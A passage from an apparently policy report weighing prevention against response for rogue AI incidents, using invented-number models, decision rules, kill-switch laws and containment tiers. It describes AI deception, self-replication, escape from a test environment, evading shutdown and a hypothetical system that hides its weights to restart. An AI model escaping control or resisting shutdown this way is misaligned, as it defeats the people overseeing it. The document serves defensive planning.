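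If q is 95%, response gets nothing under the invented curves above until the budget exceeds 19 units, so the conclusion follows from the premise for most plausible budgets. However, Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is about superintelligence, and a planner's q has to cover every system that might go rogue. Suppose the next serious incident is equally likely to involve a system that nobody could stop or a weaker one that responders have time to contain. The planner's q is then 50%, and response should get 16% of a 4-unit budget. If the weaker system would do only a quarter as much harm, q weighted by harm is 80%, and the whole budget should go to prevention. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much damage a system short of superintelligence could do.

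### Whether weaker systems would act first

A weaker system might have reasons not to wait. If its developer plans to replace it within months, acting now, despite poor odds, is its only chance. It might also overestimate its abilities, or have a goal much more limited than control of the world. Any of these could produce an incident that people have time to stop.

Responders could contain such an incident and learn from it before facing a more capable system. Kraus argues that the route to superintelligence could easily include visible disruption, such as job losses, scams and terrorist attacks, and that public alarm could lead governments to act. Yudkowsky and Soares are sceptical. They point out that governments did not stop research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though some scientists suspected that a laboratory leak had caused the COVID-19 pandemic. They also expect some companies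 to use an AI-assisted attack as a reason to build more capable AI for defence.

Kraus also questions whether a sharp boundary separates systems that are safe to study from systems that are too powerful to stop. If ability increases gradually, engineers could use each generation to improve the safety of the next. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares may be assuming a sudden leap, like the one between chimpanzees and humans, and he considers such a leap far from certain.

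One reply is that the boundary exists even without a leap. A comment in *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes between failures that people can observe and learn from and failures that kill the observers. Even if systems improve gradually, a method tested only where failure is survivable must at some point work on the first attempt where failure is fatal. This is a good argument against relying on experience with weak systems, but it does not show that q is close to 1. It also applies to alignment research, which is one form of prevention, because researchers would be testing their techniques on weak systems too. That is why MIRI's team wants to prevent dangerous systems from being built rather than try to make them safe during development.

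The same caution applies to successes. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) endorses a panel's conclusion that stopping OpenAI's rogue agents in the summer of 2026 offers no assurance that people could control more capable systems. Such a success is evidence about g for the systems involved, but it provides little evidence about q for their successors.

### Whether physical limits leave time to respond

Even a superintelligence needs electricity, chips and some way to act on the physical world. Kraus argues that intelligence is not the same as power, and that the fictional takeover in Yudkowsky and Soares's book depends on avoidable lapses. The fictional system steals its own weights, gets into biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Better security at the AI company and the laboratories would make each step harder. Cheap AI monitors could read a system's messages and memory for signs of a plot.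 Other AI agents, perhaps billions, might oppose a takeover by any single system. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that people would not know how to keep those agents on their side, and that the agents might cooperate with one another instead.

Gruetzemacher separates scenarios in which regaining control is impossible from those in which it is extremely costly, and argues that engineers can move some scenarios from the first group to the second. They can do this without outthinking the system if they rely on physical and mathematical limits that it cannot get round. For example, autonomous machines could require cryptographic authorisation built into their hardware, and power stations could have rapid shutdown controls that only a person on site can operate. He builds on work at RAND by Vermeer and Heitzenrater, who look for ways to close off the reliable routes of attack, so that even a superintelligent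 system has to use methods such as persuading people, which might fail or reveal what it is doing.

This kind of hardening lowers q in the formula by turning a fast scenario into a slow one, which helps only if someone can use the time gained. Suppose, with invented numbers, that q is 80% and the planner has 4 units. Putting everything into prevention leaves a risk of 20%. If the planner instead spends one unit on hardening and divides the other three as well as possible, q has to fall to 20% just to keep the risk at 20%. If q falls only to 50%, the risk rises to about 24%, because the planner has given up some prevention and has little money left for responders. With 9 units, spending one on the same hardening, which cuts q from 80% to 50%, lowers the risk from 9.8% to 9.3%.

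That calculation gives hardening no credit for deterring takeover attempts. Gruetzemacher expects it to have this effect, because a system that is unsure of winning may not try. If he is right, hardening also lowers c. But he shows only that physical limits exist, not that anyone can build controls around them fast enough or keep people from bypassing them for convenience. Nobody has tested such controls against a superintelligence, and the case for them rests on engineering judgement.

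### Effort where it can change the outcome

One might argue that none of these probabilities should matter. If response is useless in the fast scenario, funding it does nothing for those futures, and a planner should plan for the futures in which effort makes a difference, however unlikely they are. On this view, response deserves the share it would get if q were zero.

The argument works for choosing between two response projects, because the fast scenario affects both equally. The planner can ignore it and pick whichever project does more in the slow scenario. Gruetzemacher takes a similar approach. He plans containment only for the scenarios in which people could regain control, and treats the others as a reason to invest in hardening.

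The fast scenario should affect how money is divided between response and prevention, because prevention can still help there by stopping the incident from starting. The first unit of response lowers the chance of escape by an amount proportional to 1 − q, where q is the probability of the fast scenario. When q is 90%, a response project therefore has only a tenth of the value it would have if q were zero.

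A planner can safely ignore futures in which no available spending would change the outcome. Suppose that of 100 equally likely futures, 50 end badly whatever anyone does, 30 can be improved only by prevention, and 20 can be improved by both prevention and response. A planner who counts the 50 hopeless futures as fast ones will set q at 80% and give response none of a 4-unit budget. But the formula assumes that prevention works in every fast future, and it doesn't work in those 50. When they are excluded, q is 60%, and the best share for response is about 11% of the budget. The planner can also exclude futures that will turn out well without any help.

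The value of response therefore depends partly on the political prospects for prevention. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government coalition is yet willing to adopt their treaty. A funder who thinks no amount of effort will change this should treat many fast futures as hopeless and give more weight to response in the slow ones. A funder who thinks advocacy could create the political will should still count those fast futures, which favour prevention.

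### What the evidence says about speed

Nobody has measured q, and the available evidence about it is only indirect. It covers how quickly AI is improving, what existing systems can do in tests, and what experts expect.

If AI systems begin to drive their own improvement, responders may have very little time between the last system they can contain and the first one they cannot. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this process is already self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. Its answer depends on the strength of a loop in which better AI makes research more productive, which leads to better algorithms, which in turn produce better AI.

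They estimate the three links separately and multiply them. Progress becomes self-sustaining if the product exceeds 1.

- Research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so they put the return to research at about 1.
- They measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. An increase in algorithmic efficiency of about 2.7 times adds roughly 6.5 points.
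- There is almost no direct evidence on how much each extra point adds to research productivity. For the product to exceed 1, it would have to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

To estimate the missing number, Cunningham and colleagues compared two Anthropic models 16 points apart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and the later Claude Opus 4.8. Studies from the time of the earlier model found no clear productivity gain. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold. Reaching that threshold would have required about a ninefold gain over the same period.

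Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put current systems further below the threshold. But 9% is an average, and they think the gain per point is rising, so the latest models could be closer to the threshold than the average implies. They call the calculation very rough and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. Political opposition or a shortage of computing power or data could also slow the loop. In the first three months of 2026, local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects.

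Even a reliable answer would settle only part of the question. Rapid progress in AI research makes dangerous jumps in ability more likely, and Cunningham and colleagues note that it would leave less time to put safeguards in place. But it does not determine how long an incident would take. A system that emerged from years of steady progress could do its damage in a weekend, while one that emerged from a burst of progress in software and mathematics could spend months trying to acquire factories or laboratories.

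Tests of self-replication are closer to an actual rogue AI incident. A system that can copy itself to outside servers and keep the copies running is much harder to switch off. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, published in October 2026, reviews two studies of self-replication. Pan and colleagues reported success, although they did not demonstrate the whole process. Black and colleagues tested the component skills and found that models fell short of what self-replication would require. Neither study showed a system maintaining itself without human help while acquiring resources and avoiding detection. The review rates the evidence as "speculative" because the results conflict.

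Both studies date from 2025, so they may understate what current systems can do. More importantly, replication occurs in slow scenarios as well as fast ones. A clear positive result would be a reason to worry more and spend more in total, but to estimate q, planners would also need to know how quickly the copies spread and how soon anyone noticed.

The October 2026 review, which covers systems available up to mid-2025, examines 19 studies and eight abilities or tendencies that could contribute to loss of control. Its overall judgement is that loss of control is "weakly plausible". This describes the quality and direction of the evidence for the risk, not its probability. Most results point towards the risk, but they come from artificial settings that may not resemble actual use.

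Two of the eight are especially relevant to q because they could help a system stay hidden. The review finds deliberate deception weakly plausible, based on seven assessments, most of them positive, but most of the studies prompted or strongly guided the models towards deception. It finds situational awareness, which includes knowing when one is being tested, "weakly implausible", though a more generous reading of the same studies would reverse that judgement. The review also warns that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically without creating the danger they are studying. The lack of strong evidence for fast scenarios therefore does little to show that q is low.

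Expert forecasts suggest very different views of how suddenly AI might improve. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 forecasting exercise in which the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in the effective computing power behind AI would speed up threefold by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) gave an 8% chance. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts concern different events, so they do not contradict each other.

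Estimates of the risk of catastrophe vary just as much. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. According to *Who Can Say No?*, Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests alignment methods for weaknesses, puts the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told a journalist that his chance of dying because of AI was 99.5%.

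A forecast of catastrophe combines the chance that an incident begins with the chance that nobody contains it, so planners cannot work out q from it. To use invented numbers, a 10% risk could mean that c is 10% and every incident is fast, or that c is 50%, a tenth of incidents are fast, and responders fail in about 11% of the slow ones. In the first case, further response spending would achieve nothing. In the second, about half of the remaining risk comes from slow incidents that better responders might contain. Forecasts would be much more useful for dividing a budget if forecasters also stated how long they expect defenders to have between the first detectable sign of an incident and the point of no return. Until they do, planners can defend values of q that imply very different budgets. To avoid this problem, planners could adopt a decision rule that needs no probabilities or find a way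 to learn the speed before committing the money.

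## Choosing when the odds cannot be agreed

A planner who knew q, the probability that an incident would be fast, could divide a budget with the two-scenario formula. If advisers' estimates of q ranged from 5% to 95%, the planner could average them, but the average would be no better founded than the estimates. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, explain in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) why more discussion may not help. People can base a probability on a record of similar events, as car insurers do, or on an exact model, as poker players do. Advanced AI offers neither, so estimates of its risks are personal judgements, and they often differ by a factor of ten or more.

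The disagreement is also harmful in itself. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites experiments in which players decide how much to contribute towards averting a climate catastrophe. When they don't know how much is enough, contributions collapse, even among players who want to cooperate and understand the stakes, because each expects the others to give less. Mengesha thinks AI safety has the same weakness. If so, planners who wait for everyone to agree on q may end up with too little prevention and too little response.

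### Three rules applied to one table

Some decision rules don't require an estimate of q. The table below compares three ways to divide a budget of 4 units, using the same invented curves as before.

| Share for response | Risk if fast | Risk if slow | Average at even odds | Worst case | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 8.9 points |
| A quarter | 25% | 12.5% | 18.8% | 25% | 5 points |
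| A half | 33.3% | 11.1% | 22.2% | 33.3% | 13.3 points |

*Illustration with invented numbers. Without any spending the risk would be 100%.*

In the second row, three units of prevention cut the chance of an incident to 25%. If the incident is fast, the final risk is also 25%. If it is slow, the one unit of response halves the risk to 12.5%.

The simplest rule is to treat the two scenarios as equally likely and choose the split with the lowest average, which gives a quarter of the effort to response. This amounts to setting q at 50% because nobody has a better number, and an adviser who believes q is 95% has no reason to accept the rule.

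A more cautious planner looks only at the worst outcome in each row and picks the row where it is least bad. A fast incident is never easier to contain than a slow one, so under this formula the worst-case rule means preparing only for the fast scenario, as if q were 100%. The planner therefore puts nothing into response, whatever the budget.

Under the third rule, minimax regret, the planner compares each choice with the best one in hindsight and picks the one with the smallest worst-case regret. If the incident is fast, the best choice was to put no effort into response, for a risk of 20%. A planner who put a quarter of the effort into response faces a risk of 25%, a regret of 5 percentage points. If the incident is slow, the best choice was an equal division, for a risk of 11.1%, and the same planner's regret is 1.4 points. The worst-case regret is therefore 5 points for a quarter, compared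 with 8.9 for no effort and 13.3 for half, so the planner chooses a quarter.

A planner who can choose any division, not just these three, would give response about 16% of the effort, which lowers the greatest regret to 2.9 points. The same division is best when q is about 51%. In this example, minimax regret therefore leads to nearly the same division as assuming even odds, but the planner can defend the choice without claiming to know the odds.

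The choice under minimax regret depends on harm as well as speed. If an escape in the slow scenario did less than about 56% as much harm as one in the fast scenario, the first row would be the minimax regret choice.

However, people who disagree about q may not need any of these rules. Of the three divisions, giving response a quarter of the effort has the lowest expected risk for any q between about 14% and 60%, so two advisers who put q at 20% and 55% would both have reason to prefer it. Before trying to resolve a disagreement about q, it is worth checking whether it changes the decision.

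### Testing plans across many futures

Besides speed, real planners are unsure how well prevention works, how well response works, and which developers a treaty could reach. Robust decision making is a method for such problems. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, writes that it aims "not to make better predictions, but to yield better decisions". Analysts use a computer model to calculate how several candidate plans would perform in hundreds or thousands of futures, each based on different assumptions. They then look for the conditions under which each plan fails.

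Mengesha contrasts this with the usual approach of forecasting first and acting on the forecast. When nobody can forecast well, the parties tend either to do nothing because they can't agree on the assumptions, or to settle on a plan that fails when events turn out differently.

A small example of the method, again with invented numbers, uses the three divisions above. Prevention and response may each be either as productive per unit as the planner hopes or only half as productive. Combined with the two speeds, these possibilities give eight futures. The planner wants a risk of 25% or less.

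- Giving response nothing meets the target in every future where prevention works as hoped, and misses it in every other.
- Giving response a quarter meets the target in all the same futures. It also meets it when prevention disappoints, as long as the incident is slow and response works as hoped.
- Giving response half meets the target in every slow future and misses it in every fast one.

For this target, putting a quarter of the effort into response is better than putting in none, and the analysis also shows what would make that plan fail. But the result depends on the target. If the planner insisted on 20% or less, the plan with a quarter for response would miss it in every fast future, while the plan with none would still meet it whenever prevention worked as hoped. It would also be a mistake to choose the plan that succeeds in the most futures, because that treats all the futures as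 equally likely and so brings the disputed probabilities back in.

For rogue AI, the method would need a model that links spending to the chance of an incident and the chance of an escape. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a project proposal on the forum LessWrong, suggests building a shared open-source model that could generate tens of thousands of scenarios for policy organisations to adapt. Its author was not aware of anyone doing this for AI governance. The software already exists, including a standard technique for finding clusters of futures in which a plan fails. Deciding what to put in the model is harder. If nobody knows how much a monitoring team lowers g, running the model with a thousand different values won't show which range is realistic.

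The proposal pairs the method with adaptive planning, in which planners choose signposts in advance and change course when one appears. A signpost for rogue AI might be an AI replicating itself in a test, which would trigger more spending on containment. According to the proposal, however, if companies or governments keep such evidence secret, planners may not see the signpost until they already have to react. This is a serious weakness in the fast scenario, because planners may never get the chance to correct the plan.

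A shared model could also lead every organisation using it to make the same mistake, as the proposal points out. Using several models with different assumptions would help. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), Lempert treats this kind of pluralism as central to the approach.

Mengesha proposes a "Scenario Response Registry", which would need much less modelling. A public authority would publish scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what they would do in each, when, and with what resources. One scenario might be a model that copies itself out of a laboratory but fails to improve itself. Mengesha finds no explicit trigger for this case in current company policies. Organisations that cannot agree on how likely it is can still compare their plans, and might discover that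 each expects another to act first.

Mengesha accepts that prevention still comes out ahead in expected-value calculations for existential risk, and doesn't present any of this as a substitute for prevention. The argument is about where additional effort would do the most good, given how much already goes to prevention.

### How a dislike of unknown odds affects spending

Planners may also care about how uncertain the odds are. In experiments, many people prefer a bet with a 50% chance of winning to one whose chance is equally likely to be 25% or 75%, although both bets win half the time on average. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. It differs from risk aversion, which is a dislike of uncertain outcomes even when the odds are known.

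*The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection* (Alary, Gollier and Treich, 2012) shows that, under certain conditions, ambiguity aversion raises self-insurance (limiting a loss) but lowers self-protection (making the loss less likely). If response is self-insurance and prevention is self-protection, the result seems to imply that people who dislike unknown odds should move money towards response.

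In their model, a person considers several possible values for the probability of a loss, p. Each value gives a level of expected utility, U. An ambiguity-averse person applies a concave function φ to each U before averaging, so that the worse possibilities count for more. The effect on behaviour is the same as replacing the average of p with a more pessimistic number:

p̂ = E[p × φ′(U)] / E[φ′(U)]

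Here E means the average over the possible values of p, and φ′, the slope of φ, is the weight on each value. This slope is greater where U is low, which happens when p is high, so p̂ is larger than the plain average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a house fire is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, and that the worse case has twice the weight. The plain average is 30%, but the owner behaves as if the chance were about 37%.

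Sprinklers reduce the damage after a fire has started, so they become more attractive as a fire seems more likely. Safer wiring becomes less attractive if it cuts the chance of a fire by a fixed amount, say five percentage points, whether that chance was 10% or 50%. The benefit is then the same however likely a fire seems, but paying for the wiring becomes a greater sacrifice on average, because the owner pays whether or not the house burns down, and money matters more to someone who has lost a house. If a pound matters five times as much after a fire, the average sacrifice per pound spent rises from 2.2 to about 2.5 times what it would be without a fire when the perceived chance of one goes from 30% to 37%, so the owner spends less on wiring.

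The result for self-protection depends on four conditions. The ambiguity must concern only the probability of the loss, and the loss must leave the person sufficiently worse off. The person must become less averse to a given risk as they grow richer, and spending on prevention must not narrow the range of possible probabilities. Alary and colleagues note that a 2011 paper by Snow found the opposite for prevention that cuts every possible probability by the same proportion. Halving a 50% chance removes 25 percentage points, while halving a 10% chance removes only 5, so this kind of prevention helps most in the case that worries the person most. The halving rule and the curves in the table above both assume this kind of prevention.

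The timing of the effort matters too. In *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention* (2014), Berger considers people who make an effort in one period and face the possible loss in a later one, such as a young person who takes up sport to avoid a heart attack in old age. They make the effort before anyone knows whether the loss will occur, so pessimism about the loss no longer makes the effort more painful and can affect only its benefit.

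Berger finds that ambiguity aversion then raises self-insurance, and also raises self-protection when the effort reduces the ambiguity. His result requires "ambiguity prudence", meaning that a person's aversion to ambiguity does not increase as their prospects improve. If the effort leaves the ambiguity unchanged, people whose aversion decreases as their prospects improve spend more on self-protection, while people whose aversion is constant spend the same as someone who doesn't mind ambiguity. Berger considers it less plausible that effort increases ambiguity, and in that case his conditions no longer guarantee more self-protection.

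### Whether these results apply to rogue AI

Berger's timing fits rogue AI better because prevention and response capacity must both be funded well before an incident. As with risk aversion, the one-period argument for spending less on self-protection no longer applies if the loss is extinction.

It is also unclear whether response counts as self-insurance or self-protection, because that depends on what the loss is. If the loss is the incident itself, response reduces its size and is self-insurance. If the loss is losing control, response lowers the probability g and is self-protection, like prevention. A government worried about damage to its economy and one worried only about permanent loss of control could therefore apply the same theorem to the same monitoring team and reach opposite conclusions. Alary and colleagues suggest that the distinction may be harder to maintain when probabilities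 are ambiguous.

A more serious difficulty is that their model of self-insurance assumes that people know how much it will reduce the loss, which nobody knows for responses to a rogue AI. In the table above, putting no effort into response leaves a risk of 20% at either speed, whereas putting half into it leaves anything from 11% to 33%, depending on the speed. A planner who dislikes not knowing the speed will put more weight on the fast scenario, as if q were higher, and so will put less effort into response. A planner with infinite ambiguity aversion considers only the worst possibility, as under the worst-case rule, and puts no effort into response.

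The same reasoning works in reverse if the main doubt is about prevention. A planner who trusts emergency shutdown controls but has no idea whether alignment research works will move money towards response. Whether ambiguity aversion favours prevention or response therefore depends on which has the less certain results, and a planner should settle that before citing the insurance literature in support of a budget.

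### The case for resilience over restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that prevention, or at least one form of it, is more uncertain than preparing to respond. They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity and the internet did, and they think their disagreement with people who fear superintelligence will persist. They therefore want governments to prefer policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

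They argue that resilience passes this test. They use the word broadly, for measures taken in advance to limit harm from unpredictable shocks, so it covers much of what this report calls response. Early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and technical expertise in government would be useful whether AI turns out to be ordinary or extraordinary. They call such policies "no regret".

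Nonproliferation, or limiting how many people can build or obtain powerful AI, fails the test in their view. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and falling costs will make the limits harder to enforce. If the limits work, society comes to depend on a few models and companies. A single leak of model weights could then defeat the whole policy. They compare this dependence to the early 2000s, when so many computers ran Microsoft Windows that one worm could infect many of them.

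Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2026) replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI really is normal. According to their summary, Thompson argues that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary government action. They respond that controls on nuclear weapons could work, at great expense, because the weapons need enriched uranium, but that AI has no such bottleneck and openly available models are at most months behind the leading ones. If restriction gains only a few months, they argue, the priority should be to use those months to prepare.

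They are in effect adding a scenario to the table. Suppose a leaked model makes all earlier prevention useless but the resulting incident is slow. With the same invented curves, the risk is 100% if response got nothing, 50% if it got a quarter and 33% if it got half. With this scenario included, a planner using either the worst-case rule or minimax regret would choose the equal division. The worst-case rule is especially sensitive to which scenarios are listed. If someone adds a leaked model that also acts too fast to stop, the worst-case risk is 100% for every division, so the rule no longer distinguishes between them. Minimax regret still does, because every division does equally badly in that scenario and so has no regret there.

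This is an extreme example, since a leak would rarely undo all prevention. Also, Narayanan and Kapoor criticize restrictions on who may build AI, not prevention as a whole, so their criticism does little to weaken the case for training models to behave safely or guarding their weights. Their point about falling costs does apply to Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, but that treaty would also bind the leading developers instead of leaving powerful AI in the hands of a few.

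### Misuse, speed and the limits of "no regret"

Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest evidence concerns people who use AI to do harm. They state in their 2026 essay that the argument is about misuse and about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. Email filters can stop a fraudulent message whoever wrote it, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders. When computer worms first appeared, attackers had the advantage until defenders caught up through better software, faster repairs and payments to people who reported flaws. That history is encouraging for slow scenarios, but a similar recovery depends on surviving the period in which attackers have the advantage.

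They discuss rogue systems in the 2025 essay and call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative risk they consider. They expect organisations to test a system in minor roles before trusting it with important ones, and so to discover early if it misinterprets instructions. To the objection that a system might behave well until it had enough power, they reply that deception is an engineering problem and that AI will also help people detect it. This is plausible for systems not much more capable than their overseers, but much less reassuring for a system that could recognise the tests. A system can also cause trouble without holding an important role. CNAS notes that the OpenAI models behind the hacking incident disclosed in July 2026 had escaped from an isolated testing environment.

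Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" when its true level might be zero and research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth. It was always either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the matter. Uncertainty about the speed of a rogue AI is probably partly of this kind. But until someone does the research to resolve it, the possibility that a rogue AI would be fast remains a reason to spend money on prevention.

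They also concede that some resilience measures could backfire. For example, releasing models openly gives defenders better tools and prevents a few companies from becoming too powerful, but it might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course, which again assumes there will be time to do so.

Even measures labeled "no regret" take money from prevention if both draw on the same budget. An early warning system may do no harm in the fast scenario, but the money could have gone to preventing the incident. This is why giving response a quarter carries a regret of 5 points in the table. The label is fair when the alternative is spending the money on something unrelated to AI risk.

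Some people reach similar conclusions from the opposite premise. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, calls Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong" but accepts that their policy conclusions may be right. Its author thinks slowing down defensive work would be especially dangerous if AI is not normal. This agreement makes the case for stronger defences less dependent on which premise is right, but it doesn't show how much money to take from prevention to pay for them.

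### Awareness and rapid response

In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), CNAS starts from the same uncertainty and recommends that the US government build the ability to notice changes and act on them quickly. It calls for incident response, policymaking that can adapt as threats develop, and "situational awareness", which is officials' ability to detect and understand new AI abilities. The three support one another, since officials who understand what models can do will write better response plans, and they can learn from each incident which rules need to change.

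CNAS argues against waiting for clear evidence because effective safeguards take time to develop. It also warns that a disaster could turn the public against AI, much as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl held back nuclear power for decades. That warning is about protecting American leadership in AI and will not persuade readers who would welcome a slowdown, but the argument about development time applies to anyone who thinks an incident is likely.

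Many of CNAS's proposals cost little compared with an incident. They include protecting whistleblowers, rehearsing with companies, and drawing up contingency plans so that officials can act faster when a risk appears. CNAS also wants the government to prepare a system of mandatory testing and information sharing in case voluntary arrangements are not enough. This last idea suits a divided government because people who disagree about the danger can still agree on what evidence would change their minds.

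The value of awareness shows up in the earlier example. Suppose that q is 50%, and that a monitoring office could tell the planner which scenario to expect before anyone committed the money. The planner would put all 4 units into prevention if the answer was fast and divide them equally if it was slow. The average risk would be 15.6%, compared with 18.5% for the best division made without this knowledge. It would be worth giving up about a sixth of the budget to get it. (These numbers are invented, and no real office could be so certain.)

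Other proposals also avoid relying on one forecast. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) takes no position on how soon AI will match human abilities across the board, but argues that governments need their own capacity to evaluate the most dangerous models, including the risk of losing control of one. It suggests a playbook of options for when AI begins to improve itself meaningfully. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should prioritise avoiding strategic disaster whatever course the technology takes, without trying to win a race or restrict progress. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) concludes that public governance should not depend on a single forecast of progress to 2030, although it does not test its proposed model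 empirically.

All of these proposals work best if warning signs appear well before the decisive incident. If the first clear sign is the fast incident itself, it will be too late to divide the money differently. Governments can improve their chances of early warning by testing models before release and inside the laboratories, because waiting for trouble in public use would leave them much less time.

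## What response capacity is worth as insurance

Planners can think about response capacity for rogue AI much as a household thinks about fire insurance. The household pays a premium every year and usually gets nothing back, but it avoids ruin if there is a fire. Planners can then ask how much it is worth spending on response capacity each year.

### Pricing the premium

On average, standby capacity is worth buying if its yearly cost is lower than

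(yearly chance of an incident) × (share of incidents it would contain) × (loss avoided each time) − (expected yearly cost of false alarms)

In an illustration with invented numbers, the chance of an incident is 2% a year, response capacity would contain 40% of incidents, and containing one avoids a loss of $500 billion. The expected saving is 2% × 40% × $500 billion, or $4 billion a year. There is also a 1% chance each year that responders shut down networks or data centres by mistake, at a cost of $100 billion. That risk lowers the expected saving by $1 billion, so the capacity is worth up to $3 billion a year.

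The 40% should include only incidents that would have escaped without the capacity. It depends on q, the probability that an incident is fast. For example, the share would be 40% if half of all incidents were slow and responders contained four-fifths of those. If nine in ten incidents were fast, the share would drop to 8% and the expected saving to $0.8 billion. That is less than the false alarms cost, so the capacity would do more harm than good even if it were free.

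The formula also leaves out the damage from a shutdown when the alarm is real. If responders order the same $100 billion shutdown in every real incident, whether or not it works, this costs another $2 billion a year on average and lowers the value of the capacity to $1 billion a year. A government might reasonably pay somewhat more than that, as households do for fire insurance, because one large loss does more harm than the same total paid in small yearly amounts, though this reasoning is weaker for protection that can fail.

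### Switches and the power to use them

Some of the money pays for ways to switch a system off. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), AI companies are already building emergency brakes, but researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

Someone also needs the authority to order a shutdown. In July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill would require developers of the largest commercial systems to be able to restrict or shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order a developer to use that ability if, for example, a model sabotaged an instruction to shut down, or its unintended actions caused at least 10 deaths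 or $100 million in damage. Officials could start with milder orders, such as a cut in the model's computing power, and the company would carry out the order itself.

A developer can do this on servers it controls, but not on rented or hacked machines that are running a copy. Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that AI runs on phones, laptops and many kinds of network, and that people would have to find all of it before they could shut it down.

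A proposed amendment to a British cyber security bill would let ministers shut down whole data centres. Operators would have to install the equipment for this and hold regular emergency exercises, but could challenge a shutdown in the High Court. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, 11 MPs supported the amendment and the government had not endorsed it.

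Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could cut off a rogue AI's electricity both quickly and lawfully. They think officials would most want to cut the power to a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware. Even then, if the company refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Backup power could also keep the system running, as it kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. A legal power that nobody can use in time does not raise the share of incidents that responders can contain.

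### Matching the measure to the damage

Gruetzemacher gives the most detailed account of what responders should have ready. He writes that to contain a system operating globally, responders would cut off what it depends on, including data centres, networks, electricity, robots and factories. He sorts incidents into three classes by how much of this infrastructure they justify disrupting.

| Class | Extent of disruption | Against a hostile system | Against an accident |
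|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single facility | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, limits on automated decisions, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Substantial restrictions on infrastructure | Cutting networks, denying computing power, working with other countries | Emergency orders from regulators, splitting up national networks |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production | Shutdowns across several countries at once |

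*Summary of the classes proposed by Gruetzemacher.*

He proposes that officials move up to a class of measures only when the incident would do roughly as much harm as the measures themselves. In practice they would also have to allow for the chance that the alarm is false or the measures fail. In the illustration, a shutdown costs $100 billion and has a 40% chance of preventing a $500 billion loss. Officials should order it only if they are at least 50% sure that the incident is real, because at 50% the expected benefit (50% × 40% × $500 billion) equals the $100 billion cost.

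For Class 2, Gruetzemacher wants extremely confident verification and approval at the highest political level, but he acknowledges that such confidence may not come quickly. He also thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for this class because a false alarm would be so destructive. In a fast scenario, officials might therefore become confident enough to act only when it was too late for the shutdown to help.

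Responders may also be unable to escalate gradually. Gruetzemacher expects a system running in more than one data centre will often be running in many. Responders could then have to go from closing one building to restricting a large part of a country's infrastructure, with few options in between.

Even after responders contain a rogue AI, the costs continue until they neutralise it. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that splits its weights among people's home devices and leaves a small program to monitor the news. When the program detects that officials are restoring the networks, it restarts the system. One sure way to prevent this is to keep the networks off until workers have replaced the equipment, but he doubts that governments would do so unless the disaster was close to existential. A planner who budgets for a three-day shutdown could therefore badly underestimate the cost.

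The framework leaves out detection and verification, so the premium has to include those too. Gruetzemacher also acknowledges that it doesn't cover international coordination, although a widely distributed system would almost certainly cross borders.

### Making shutdowns possible and survivable

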